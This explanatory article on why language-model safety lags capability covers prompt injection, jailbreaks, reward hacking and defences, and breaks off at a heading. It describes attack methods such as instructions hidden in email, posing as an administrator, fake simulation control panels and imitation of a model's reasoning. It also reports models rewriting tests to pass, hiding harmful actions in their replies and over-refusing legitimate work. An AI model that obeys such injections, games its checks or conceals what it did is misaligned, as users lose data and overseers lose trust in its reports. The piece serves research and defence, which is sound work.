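# Why the Safety of Language Models Has Lagged Behind Their Capabilities: Prompt Injection, Cheating on Tasks, and External Classifiers

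## What does it mean that safety has lagged behind capability?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. A model's capability is what it can do when it works as intended, such as writing a program, proving a theorem or planning a trip. Its safety concerns cases where it does something its user or developer did not want, and the harm that follows. Developers have raised capability very quickly since 2025. Safety has advanced too, but people who say it "lags" mean several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

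Scores on FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, give a sense of how fast capabilities have improved. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its hardest part, Tier 4, typically by turning a few weeks of research into one problem that a computer can mark. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026).

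The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems in June 2026 and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes cannot explain the jump, because Tier 4 began with 50 problems and all models together had solved only three at launch. Even if none of the 19 faulty problems had been solved, excluding them would raise that combined score to only about 10% (three of 31).

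### From predicting text to taking actions

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, and learns to predict what comes next. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of "four score and seven", after which the most likely word is "years". The training procedure improves the predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting model holds an enormous amount of information, but it is not much use by itself because it only continues text.

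Post-training turns a language model into something people can use. Part of this stage draws on human preferences, and Stamos (2026) describes the usual procedure in *AI Safety Part I*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model, and repeat the cycle with new comparisons. The model also learns to refuse certain requests during post-training.

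The other part of post-training does not need human opinion. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a program has tests to pass, a computer can check the result and the developer can reward the model for each success. Much of the recent gain in capability has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Both parts of post-training share a weakness, because the score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model can score well without doing what the developer wants.

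An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a code terminal, over many steps. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. When the model's reply is a tool call, the wrapper runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, often without showing it to the user. This repeats until the model returns a normal answer. For example, to schedule a meeting with Alice and Bob, the agent calls one tool to find out when both are free and another to create the invitation.

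The wrapper makes the model's errors more serious because it turns a wrong sentence into a wrong action. It also has the model read a great deal of material that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

### Who causes the failure

Prompt injection is an attack by a third party. For example, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, and the agent follows the instructions and sends the user's private mail to the attacker. The user has done nothing wrong and may never notice. The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's email as one stream of text.

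In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Suppose someone wants a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up their card details. The model refuses, and the user rewrites the request until the model complies. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a domain, so a user with one does not have to start again for each request.

Reward hacking, or cheating on the task, doesn't require an attacker. The model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Models can learn to do this in training when a shortcut earns the same reward as doing the task properly.

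FrontierMath is a milder case. A model submits only a final answer, often a whole number, and gets the point if the answer is right. According to QbitAI, Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Numerical shortcuts don't break the benchmark's rules, but a right answer earns the same point whether the model found it by a shortcut or by a mathematical argument, and the problem's author was interested in the argument.

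The right defence depends on who causes the failure. In a prompt injection the user is the victim, so software can ask the user to confirm an action before the model takes it. Asking for confirmation doesn't help against a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker. When a model cheats on a task, nobody is trying to make it fail, so the relevant measure is how often it cheats in ordinary work.

The distinctions are not always clear. Rescorla points out that models sometimes refuse innocent requests, which gives honest users a reason to push back much as an attacker would. Rescorla mostly uses "safety" for failures without a malicious party and "security" for the rest, whereas Stamos uses "safety" for both. The broader sense is more useful for comparing safety with capability, because all three failures limit what people can entrust to a model.

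Developers supplement the model's own training with classifiers. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels an input, an output or a whole exchange as allowed or not. The system around the main model can use that label to block the exchange, even when the main model would have complied.

False positives, which are harmless requests that a classifier blocks, make a model less useful. OpenAI warned in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems. Stamos says that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and Google DeepMind have loosened restrictions around chemical, biological and nuclear topics after finding that the restrictions blocked legitimate use.

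### One failure in a thousand

Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of test scenarios in which they work. This figure means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker had. For example, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an older study that had reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 attempts at each forbidden request and needed only one to succeed, while the second had a single attempt.

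The arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that comes to 98%.

A model that behaves properly 99.9% of the time is an excellent assistant. Someone who sends it 20 requests a day will see a failure about once every seven weeks, and will probably notice and ask again. But an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts will succeed once on average, and has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 3,000 attempts, that chance rises to 95%. To keep it to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the model would have to fail only about once in 100,000 attempts, a failure rate a hundred times lower.

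This is the difference between average-case performance, which is how well a model does on the requests it usually gets, and worst-case performance, which is how well it does on inputs someone has picked because the model fails on them.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. A developer can close an account after the first hundred suspicious requests, but an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than one who retries blindly.

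The average also doesn't show how the failures are spread across requests. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time. If one forbidden request in a hundred always gets through and the others never do, an attacker who tries each request a thousand times still gets only 1% of them through. If every request gets through 1% of the time, the same attacker gets nearly all of them through. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a version of this in experiments on Llama 2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from 2023. Over most of the range they tested, making the model's output more random left the success rate of a single attempt at around 20%, but raised the success rate over 49 attempts because more requests had at least a small chance of getting through.

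Repeated attempts help whoever needs only one success, and in capability tests that is often the model. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a piece of software does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, by OpenAI's figures. A programmer can often check four attempts and discard three, but a company can't take back customer records that its agent has leaked. So a model that is right nearly every time can seem ready for use as a tool and still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying until one attack works.

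### Three meanings of "lag"

The claim that safety has lagged behind capability can mean three things. The bluntest is that safety is getting worse, so newer models fail more often than older ones given the same test and number of attempts. The second is that safety is improving, but more slowly than capability. The third is that safety is improving, but the standard it has to meet is rising faster because people entrust models with more. Later sections test all three.

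Even the first is harder to check than it sounds, because "safety" covers several properties, and a new model can improve on one while getting worse on another. OpenAI describes Astra as its most aligned model, meaning roughly the one that best follows its users' and developers' intentions. But the company also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

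The second claim fits the test results of AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Its staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but finding them now takes more expert time for certain models and kinds of request. Computer Weekly reported that the time rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but is still relatively high.

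Whether that counts as slow depends on the comparison. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the share of problems that the best model got wrong fell from about 95% to 2.4% in fourteen months, roughly a fortyfold drop. A rise from ten minutes to seven hours of expert work would also be about fortyfold. These similar ratios don't show that safety kept pace with capability, because attacker time and mathematics problems have no common unit. Comparing failure rates for both over the same period would be fairer, but the result would still depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. The AISI result shows only that breaking the safeguards took more expert work and remained possible.

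The third claim can be true even if models become safer. The expected harm from a model is roughly the number of actions it takes, times the share that go wrong, times the damage each failure does. If the failure rate falls tenfold while people hand over a hundred times as many actions, there will be ten times as many failures. If those actions also shift from drafting emails to running company systems, each failure will do more damage too.

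In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic rated it the best-aligned model the company had released so far, but also considered it the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The model was significantly more capable than any earlier one and was used with more autonomy. Anthropic's explanation, quoted by the Institute for Security and Technology in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who can put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would because the guide's skill takes them on harder climbs. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), likewise expects AI to keep moving into higher-stakes work while alignment research is still under way.

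## Why can a language model not reliably tell instructions from data?

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text and must infer from that text whose instructions to follow.

### One sequence of tokens

Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages. The wrapper starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions for the assistant, and then adds the user's request. When the model calls a tool, the wrapper appends the result, such as a web page or the full text of an email. It converts all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model then computes which token should come next.

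The wrapper uses special tokens to mark where the system prompt, the user's turn and a tool's result begin and end. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, call these parts roles, and describe the intended rule that the model should use the content of a tool result but never obey it. Software inserts the markers, so an outsider is not supposed to be able to add a genuine one. But the markers don't enforce the rule. A role marker is one more token in the sequence, and how strongly it affects the model's predictions depends on training. An operating system, by contrast, decides whether a program may delete a file with a yes-or-no check that doesn't depend on what the file contains.

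The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a given token starts with the same vector whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on how the model divides text into tokens. After this first step, the model's layers combine each token's vector with those of earlier tokens through a process called attention. This lets the model take the markers into account, but it also lets the text of an email influence whether the model calls a tool.

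Whether the model obeys a sentence therefore depends on a learned tendency, not an enforced rule. Ye and colleagues tested what shapes this tendency. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in five different role markers and trained an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise which marker was present. Because the passages were the same under every marker, the probe could learn only the marker's effect. The researchers then relabelled real user messages as tool results. In four models, the probe assigned a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. So the models represented text that sounded like a user's as user text, whatever its label.

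How user-like the probe rated a command predicted whether an attack worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command was rated least user-like and 70% of the time when it was rated most user-like. This correlation doesn't prove that the model obeys because it misreads the command as the user's, since the surrounding text could affect both. A separate experiment on harmful requests gives better evidence. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they rewrote the same argument in a different style, success fell to 10%. The researchers probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may distinguish roles better.

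### From request to hijacked action

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from its tests of Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for an agent. Nothing happens at first. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply.

While searching the inbox for the task, the agent opens the attacker's email, whose text is now in the same sequence as the user's request. When the model chooses its next action, it gives the email's instructions the authority that only the user's should have. It writes and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive and never writes the out-of-office reply.

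Only one step in this chain went wrong. The user made a sensible request, and the agent needed to read email to carry it out and was allowed to send email. The software that carries out the model's actions handles a resignation letter like any other email. OpenAI then retrained the model, and the agent now catches this particular injection and asks the user how to proceed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

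### Why the fix for databases does not carry over

The problem is older than agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would drop a translation task if the text to be translated contained a competing instruction. A day later the programmer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He was worried about applications that paste a user's text into a prompt the developer has written. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the application directly but plants instructions in material it will later read. This is the form that threatens agents, and what "prompt injection" now usually means.

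Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a website pastes whatever a visitor types as a username into an SQL command. A visitor can then type characters that end the username early and begin a new command, such as one that deletes the table of users. The database cannot detect that the second command came from a visitor.

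Programmers have a dependable remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank for the username and sends the username separately, so the database treats the username as a value even if it looks like a command. Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. But one of OpenAI's models already had two such slots, which existed only in the interface, and text in the data slot could still hijack it. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison admitted he had no reliable answer. By April 2023 he thought the two-slot solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the existing design of language models.

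Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect an equivalent fix. A database processes commands and values separately, so engineers can enforce the difference, but a language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to favour instructions, or marking some text as data, adds the distinction to a technology that doesn't inherently have it.

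David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its permissions to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C thinks they can't fully fix a language model and should instead reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

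### The comparison with scams

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later. It compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company was still optimistic about making attacks rarer and more expensive, and said its goal was an agent people could trust like a competent, security-aware colleague.

The Decoder called the comparison misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses, such as inattention and time pressure, that people can learn to overcome, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the developer can fix. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least implies that it's acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

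The Decoder is right about responsibility, since the user in the resignation example had no mistake to learn from except using the agent. But the comparison still holds in another respect. A bank clerk who has taken every training course can still accept a good enough forgery, because the job, like an email assistant's, consists of acting on documents from strangers. The assistant differs in scale, because millions of people may use the same model. An attacker can reuse an injection that works on it, but the developer's repair can also reach all of those people at once, unlike fraud training.

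### Is the flaw inherent?

Pant and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that it is, at least in models of the present design. Part of it concerns how well anyone could identify the source of a piece of text from the model's internal activity alone. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − *TV*),

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are inside the model. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With *TV* at 0.98, even a perfect judge would be wrong 1% of the time.

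The other part is that a developer can train the model on only finitely many versions of a request, while an attacker can phrase, encode or translate it in practically unlimited ways. Correct behaviour on the trained versions doesn't logically guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. The researchers conclude that no defence inside the model's shared processing can be guaranteed to stop every attack.

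This argument is sound within its limits, but its result is weaker than "impossible" suggests. No finite amount of training guarantees anything a model learns, including how to add, yet models can add very reliably. The proof rules out a guarantee but does not establish how often attacks succeed. The overlap is also certain only for the vectors at the model's input. The researchers assume it persists in the deeper layers, where the model's action is determined, and they support this assumption with measurements on one small model. When they tried five known kinds of injection on two small open-weight models, both refused every time.

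The proof also does not cover designs that enforce a separation, for example by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, or by having software outside the model decide whether to allow each action. So models lack this boundary because of how developers build them today, and a different architecture could supply one.

Marking the boundary between instructions and data would not be enough, because an agent must sometimes act on instructions in what it reads. Suppose a user writes, "Book the hotel that Priya recommends in her email." The agent has to follow the recommendation in that email. It should not follow the same recommendation in a stranger's email, nor should it comply if Priya's email also asks for the user's passwords. Even if every sentence were correctly labeled with its author, the agent would still have to work out whether the user wanted it to act on that sentence.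 An agent that never followed anything in an email could not do this task, but one that followed everything from Priya would let anyone who got into her account take over the user's.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the same difficulty in general terms, as having to find the instructions inside the data and then decide whether to follow them. Databases don't require that decision because a username never needs to be a command. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on what the user meant, and users are often vague about that. OpenAI advises against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because such broad requests make it easier for an injected instruction to pass as part of the task.

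So the flaw is inherent in a limited sense. Engineers may yet build models that track where each sentence came from, and ordinary software can restrict what a compromised agent can do. But as long as people want agents to act on other people's messages, something will have to judge which messages to act on, and that judgement can be wrong.

### Training a model to resist

Training can greatly improve how well a model tells instructions from data, but it must do so without making an agent overcautious. A model can refuse a jailbreak, whereas an agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence lets the attacker ruin the user's task. Researchers therefore measure how often the agent finishes the task as well as how often attacks succeed.

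OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It trains the model to follow the higher-ranking source of text when two conflict, with the system prompt ranked first, then the developer, the user and tool results. SecAlign, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2025, trains the model on pairs of responses to the same input, which contains an injection. The model learns to favour the response that carries out the user's task over the one that follows the attacker's instructions.

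Methods like SecAlign trained models on a small set of handmade attacks, which made the methods look more effective than they were. A static attack is fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on seven defences for a small model. On average, the best static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had looked strongest, including a successor to SecAlign. Part of the gap may come from the choice of test cases, because the researchers tested static attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had picked as vulnerable.

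The team argues that these defences are vulnerable because they check whether text looks like an injection, and an attacker can always change how text looks. Their own method, RETA, trains the agent to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. None of six adaptive attacks on two small models succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.9% and 3.8%.

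#### Attackers that learn

A defence that has to withstand adaptive attackers should probably be trained against them. OpenAI did this on a very large scale with GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as self-play. In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as making an agent leak a file, and may alter one tool result or a few files that the agent will read. It tries different attacks on the defending model, observes the results and submits its best attempt. Training rewards the attacker if the attack works, and the defender if it resists and also finishes the user's task. As the defender improves, old attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones.

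The run used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, of its main models. GPT-Red became a strong attacker. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After rehearsing in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

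OpenAI then mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the training of GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded in an exercise that used scenarios from a public hacking competition, which OpenAI had kept out of training. The model did worse on other groups of attacks and tasks held back from training, some of which OpenAI had chosen because they were especially strong. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, though some of the failures were grading errors. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

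Their most interesting result concerns attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, which worked so well for Ye and colleagues. In one set of tests, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy but not on self-play attacks, resisted 5.2% of these attacks. GPT-5.6, which had been trained on self-play attacks, resisted 95.9%. Training can evidently prevent most attacks of a specific kind. Ye and colleagues would ask whether the model now recognises where the text comes from or has only memorised what such attacks look like. The test can't settle that, because GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and the test attacks.

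In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report the largest improvement, on a model with nine billion parameters. They trained an attacker and a defender against each other and against saved earlier versions, so that the defender would still resist old attacks. They then ran two stronger models on the same tasks under attack, and trained the defender to imitate the runs in which the stronger model completed the task safely. Averaged over three runs of the same 1,187 cases, with one attempt at each case per run, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 41.3% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%.

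The 0.2% success rate is for a single attempt at each case. With eight attempts, attackers succeeded in 5.0% of cases. Independent repeats at the single-attempt rate would have succeeded in only about 2%, but the attempts came from four different attackers, and a case that is safe from one attacker may not be safe from another. All four attackers also started from the same base model as the defender. When GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, wrote the adaptive attacks in an outside test, 14.1% succeeded, down from 37.4% before training.

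The imitation stage explains much of the difference. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 0.2% on the researchers' own test but only from 15.8% to 14.1% on the test with GPT-5.4, though it helped a lot against fixed attacks from other outside tests. The defender seems to have become nearly immune to attackers like those it trained against, and moderately resistant to unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the method works as well on larger models.

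#### When more attacks teach less

Variety among the training attacks may matter more than their number. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as sources of training material. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained copies of the model on each collection, then attacked them in three new ways, two of which allowed about 250 attempts per task. They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two training methods, reinforcement learning and imitation of correct actions.

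| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked of 40, RL-Hammer attacks | Tasks hijacked of 40, PISmith attacks | Ordinary tasks finished, RL-Hammer | Ordinary tasks finished, PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 55% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 49% | 54% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 30% | 26% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 15% | 16% |

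The hijacking columns give the result for whichever of the three attacks did best. In three of the four settings, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The comparison is only between the two collections, so it does not show that training made agents worse than no training. Three of the four gaps are also only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

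The likely explanation is that the attacks repeat themselves. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it earns the same reward for using it again, so it rewords the trick for task after task. Both tools include a check meant to encourage variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters. When He and colleagues sorted the attacks by underlying strategy, they found that both collections stopped adding new strategies early on. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the collections also differed in other ways. When OpenAI used a single defender, its attackers also settled into a narrow range of strategies, so it added more defenders to widen that range.

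The right-hand columns of the table show how the training affected performance on ordinary tasks, with no attacker present. Before training, Qwen3-4B finished 62% of these tasks and Llama-8B finished 40%. Imitation produced the agents that were hardest to hijack, but it left Llama-8B finishing fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as before. An agent that gives up whenever a document contains something like a command will score well on security.

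PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the attack tool extra reward for strategies it hasn't used before, and gives the defender feedback on individual steps so that it learns to ignore an injection without abandoning the task. After training, Qwen3-4B finished 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. Attackers with about 250 attempts per task still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 test tasks, depending on the model.

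## How well do current models resist prompt injection?

The most robust commercial models of 2026 resist nearly all prompt injections written in advance. They do worse against an attacker who can see how the model responded and try again, so measured resistance depends on the attacker as well as the model. In one of the hardest tests to date, a team of attacking agents at Google DeepMind hijacked each model it attacked in at least a third of the scenarios.

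### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, gives a model some tools and an ordinary task, and puts a fixed injection in the result of a tool call. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that the leading models had saturated this and similar static benchmarks by autumn 2025. Nearly every new model scored close to the maximum, so the benchmarks could no longer separate a good defence from a very good one. Anthropic stopped reporting results from another standard test, Agent Red Teaming, for the same reason, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July.

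A defence may score almost perfectly on a static test only because it suits that test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack to suit each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and raised the success rate above 90% for most of the defences.

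None of the attack methods was new. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. In some versions, a language model wrote the inputs and learned from the scores through reinforcement learning. In others, a search program generated new attacks from old ones. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people did the same work by hand.

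Two of the defences show why static results mislead. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps to it. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One of its successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the agent carries out the attacker's task as part of fulfilling that request.

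Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, but didn't measure how much effort it would take, so the 90% figure isn't the risk an ordinary user faces. The tests also differed between defences, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The results do show that a near-zero success rate against fixed attacks is very weak evidence for a defence. Finding out how well the large developers' newest models resist determined attackers takes a different kind of test.

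### A public competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week indirect prompt injection competition with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for a prize pool of $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Entrants saw random aliases instead of the models' names, so a model's reputation could not attract or deter them.

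In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the body of a single marketing email in the inbox. To succeed, the attacker must get the assistant to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly every scenario, an attack counted as successful only if the model's final answer also gave no sign of the attack. Software checked the agent's actions, and a second judge scored the answer.

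The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than they would otherwise be because an attack counted as a success only if the model's answer also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant when the action can't be undone, such as a payment to a thief.

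The average success rate also doesn't show how many tasks were vulnerable. Only one attempt in 200 succeeded against Opus 4.5, but entrants still found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. Successful attacks on every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, so there was no sign that entrants were running out of ideas.

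General ability explained little of the difference in how well models resisted attacks. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success rates (r = −0.31), and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

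#### Attacks that travel

An attack that works on one model often works on another. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break the most robust model can therefore expect to break the others too, but practicing on a weak model does little to prepare an attacker for a strong one.

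One family of attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. The most successful strategy overall was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which exploits the same weakness that Ye and colleagues found in their experiments on roles. But most models in the competition had their reasoning mode switched off, so this result may not carry over to models that reason before they act.

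Entrants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could read the conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That description is too strong, because the rates average over all entrants, including beginners, and a more skilled attacker could do better with the same information. The competition also left out attacks that take several turns.

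### From one attempt to fifteen

Gray Swan and its partners have since built a benchmark from newer attacks, and developers now use it to compare models. It contains 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
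| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran these tests itself, including those on its competitors' models. It tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so the set-up should not have favoured Claude. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark reuses attacks people had already written. After the original competition, Gray Swan also gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. Good scores may therefore partly reflect familiarity with this style of attack, though that applies to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic.

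#### Why the simple formula fails

With a single attempt, an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − 0.969^15 ≈ 38%.

The measured figure was 20.0%, about half that. The likely reason is that the weaknesses cluster in a few scenarios.

Suppose that attacks on Sol worked 14.5% of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22. The average over all 28 would still be 3.1%. After 15 attempts an attacker would have a 90% chance in each of the six weak scenarios and no chance in the rest, which comes to 19% overall. These numbers are invented, and the real pattern is surely less tidy, but clustering alone could produce a gap of the size Anthropic measured.

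Another of Anthropic's tests shows the clustering. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of them succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning switched on. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, at that rate Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them, but it did so in only 13. The clustering was stronger when Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 succeeded, all in the same scenario.

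So a company that wants to deploy an agent learns little from the average. It needs to know whether its task resembles the one scenario where attacks succeeded or the 13 where they failed. It also cannot predict from the 15-attempt figure what would happen after a thousand attempts, because those 13 scenarios may be safe or may just take more attempts to break.

#### One model, two very different scores

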